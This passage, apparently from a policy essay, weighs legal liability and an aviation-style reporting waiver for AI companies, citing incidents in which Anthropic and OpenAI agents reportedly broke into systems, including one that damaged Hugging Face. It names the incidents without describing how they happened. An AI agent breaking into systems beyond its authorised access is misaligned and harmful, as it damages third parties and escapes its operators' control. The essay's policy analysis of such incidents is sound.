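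The value of waiving a penalty is also hard to estimate when the penalty may not exist. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to hold AI companies liable through the main federal hacking law, consumer-protection rules or new legislation. Present law provides no clear answer. Until lawmakers settle who is liable for an agent's break-in, a waiver gives developers little incentive to report and victims little to bargain with.

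Regulators deciding which companies deserve relief could start with the conditions on aviation's waiver, such as its 10-day deadline and its exclusion of accidents. If the 10-day limit applied to telling the affected party, Anthropic would have met it with a day to spare in the Philadelphia incident, and OpenAI would have missed it by 19 days in the Australian one. OpenAI told Hugging Face promptly, but the damage there was serious enough to call for an investigation instead of a waiver.

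The condition that excludes anyone with a violation in the previous five years would not work well for AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have each had several incidents within months, so one early violation would disqualify them and leave them with no reason to report later incidents. A regulator could instead refuse protection only when the same fault causes a second incident after the deadline for repairing it. A company could then report many different failures and stay protected, as long as it fixed each one on time.
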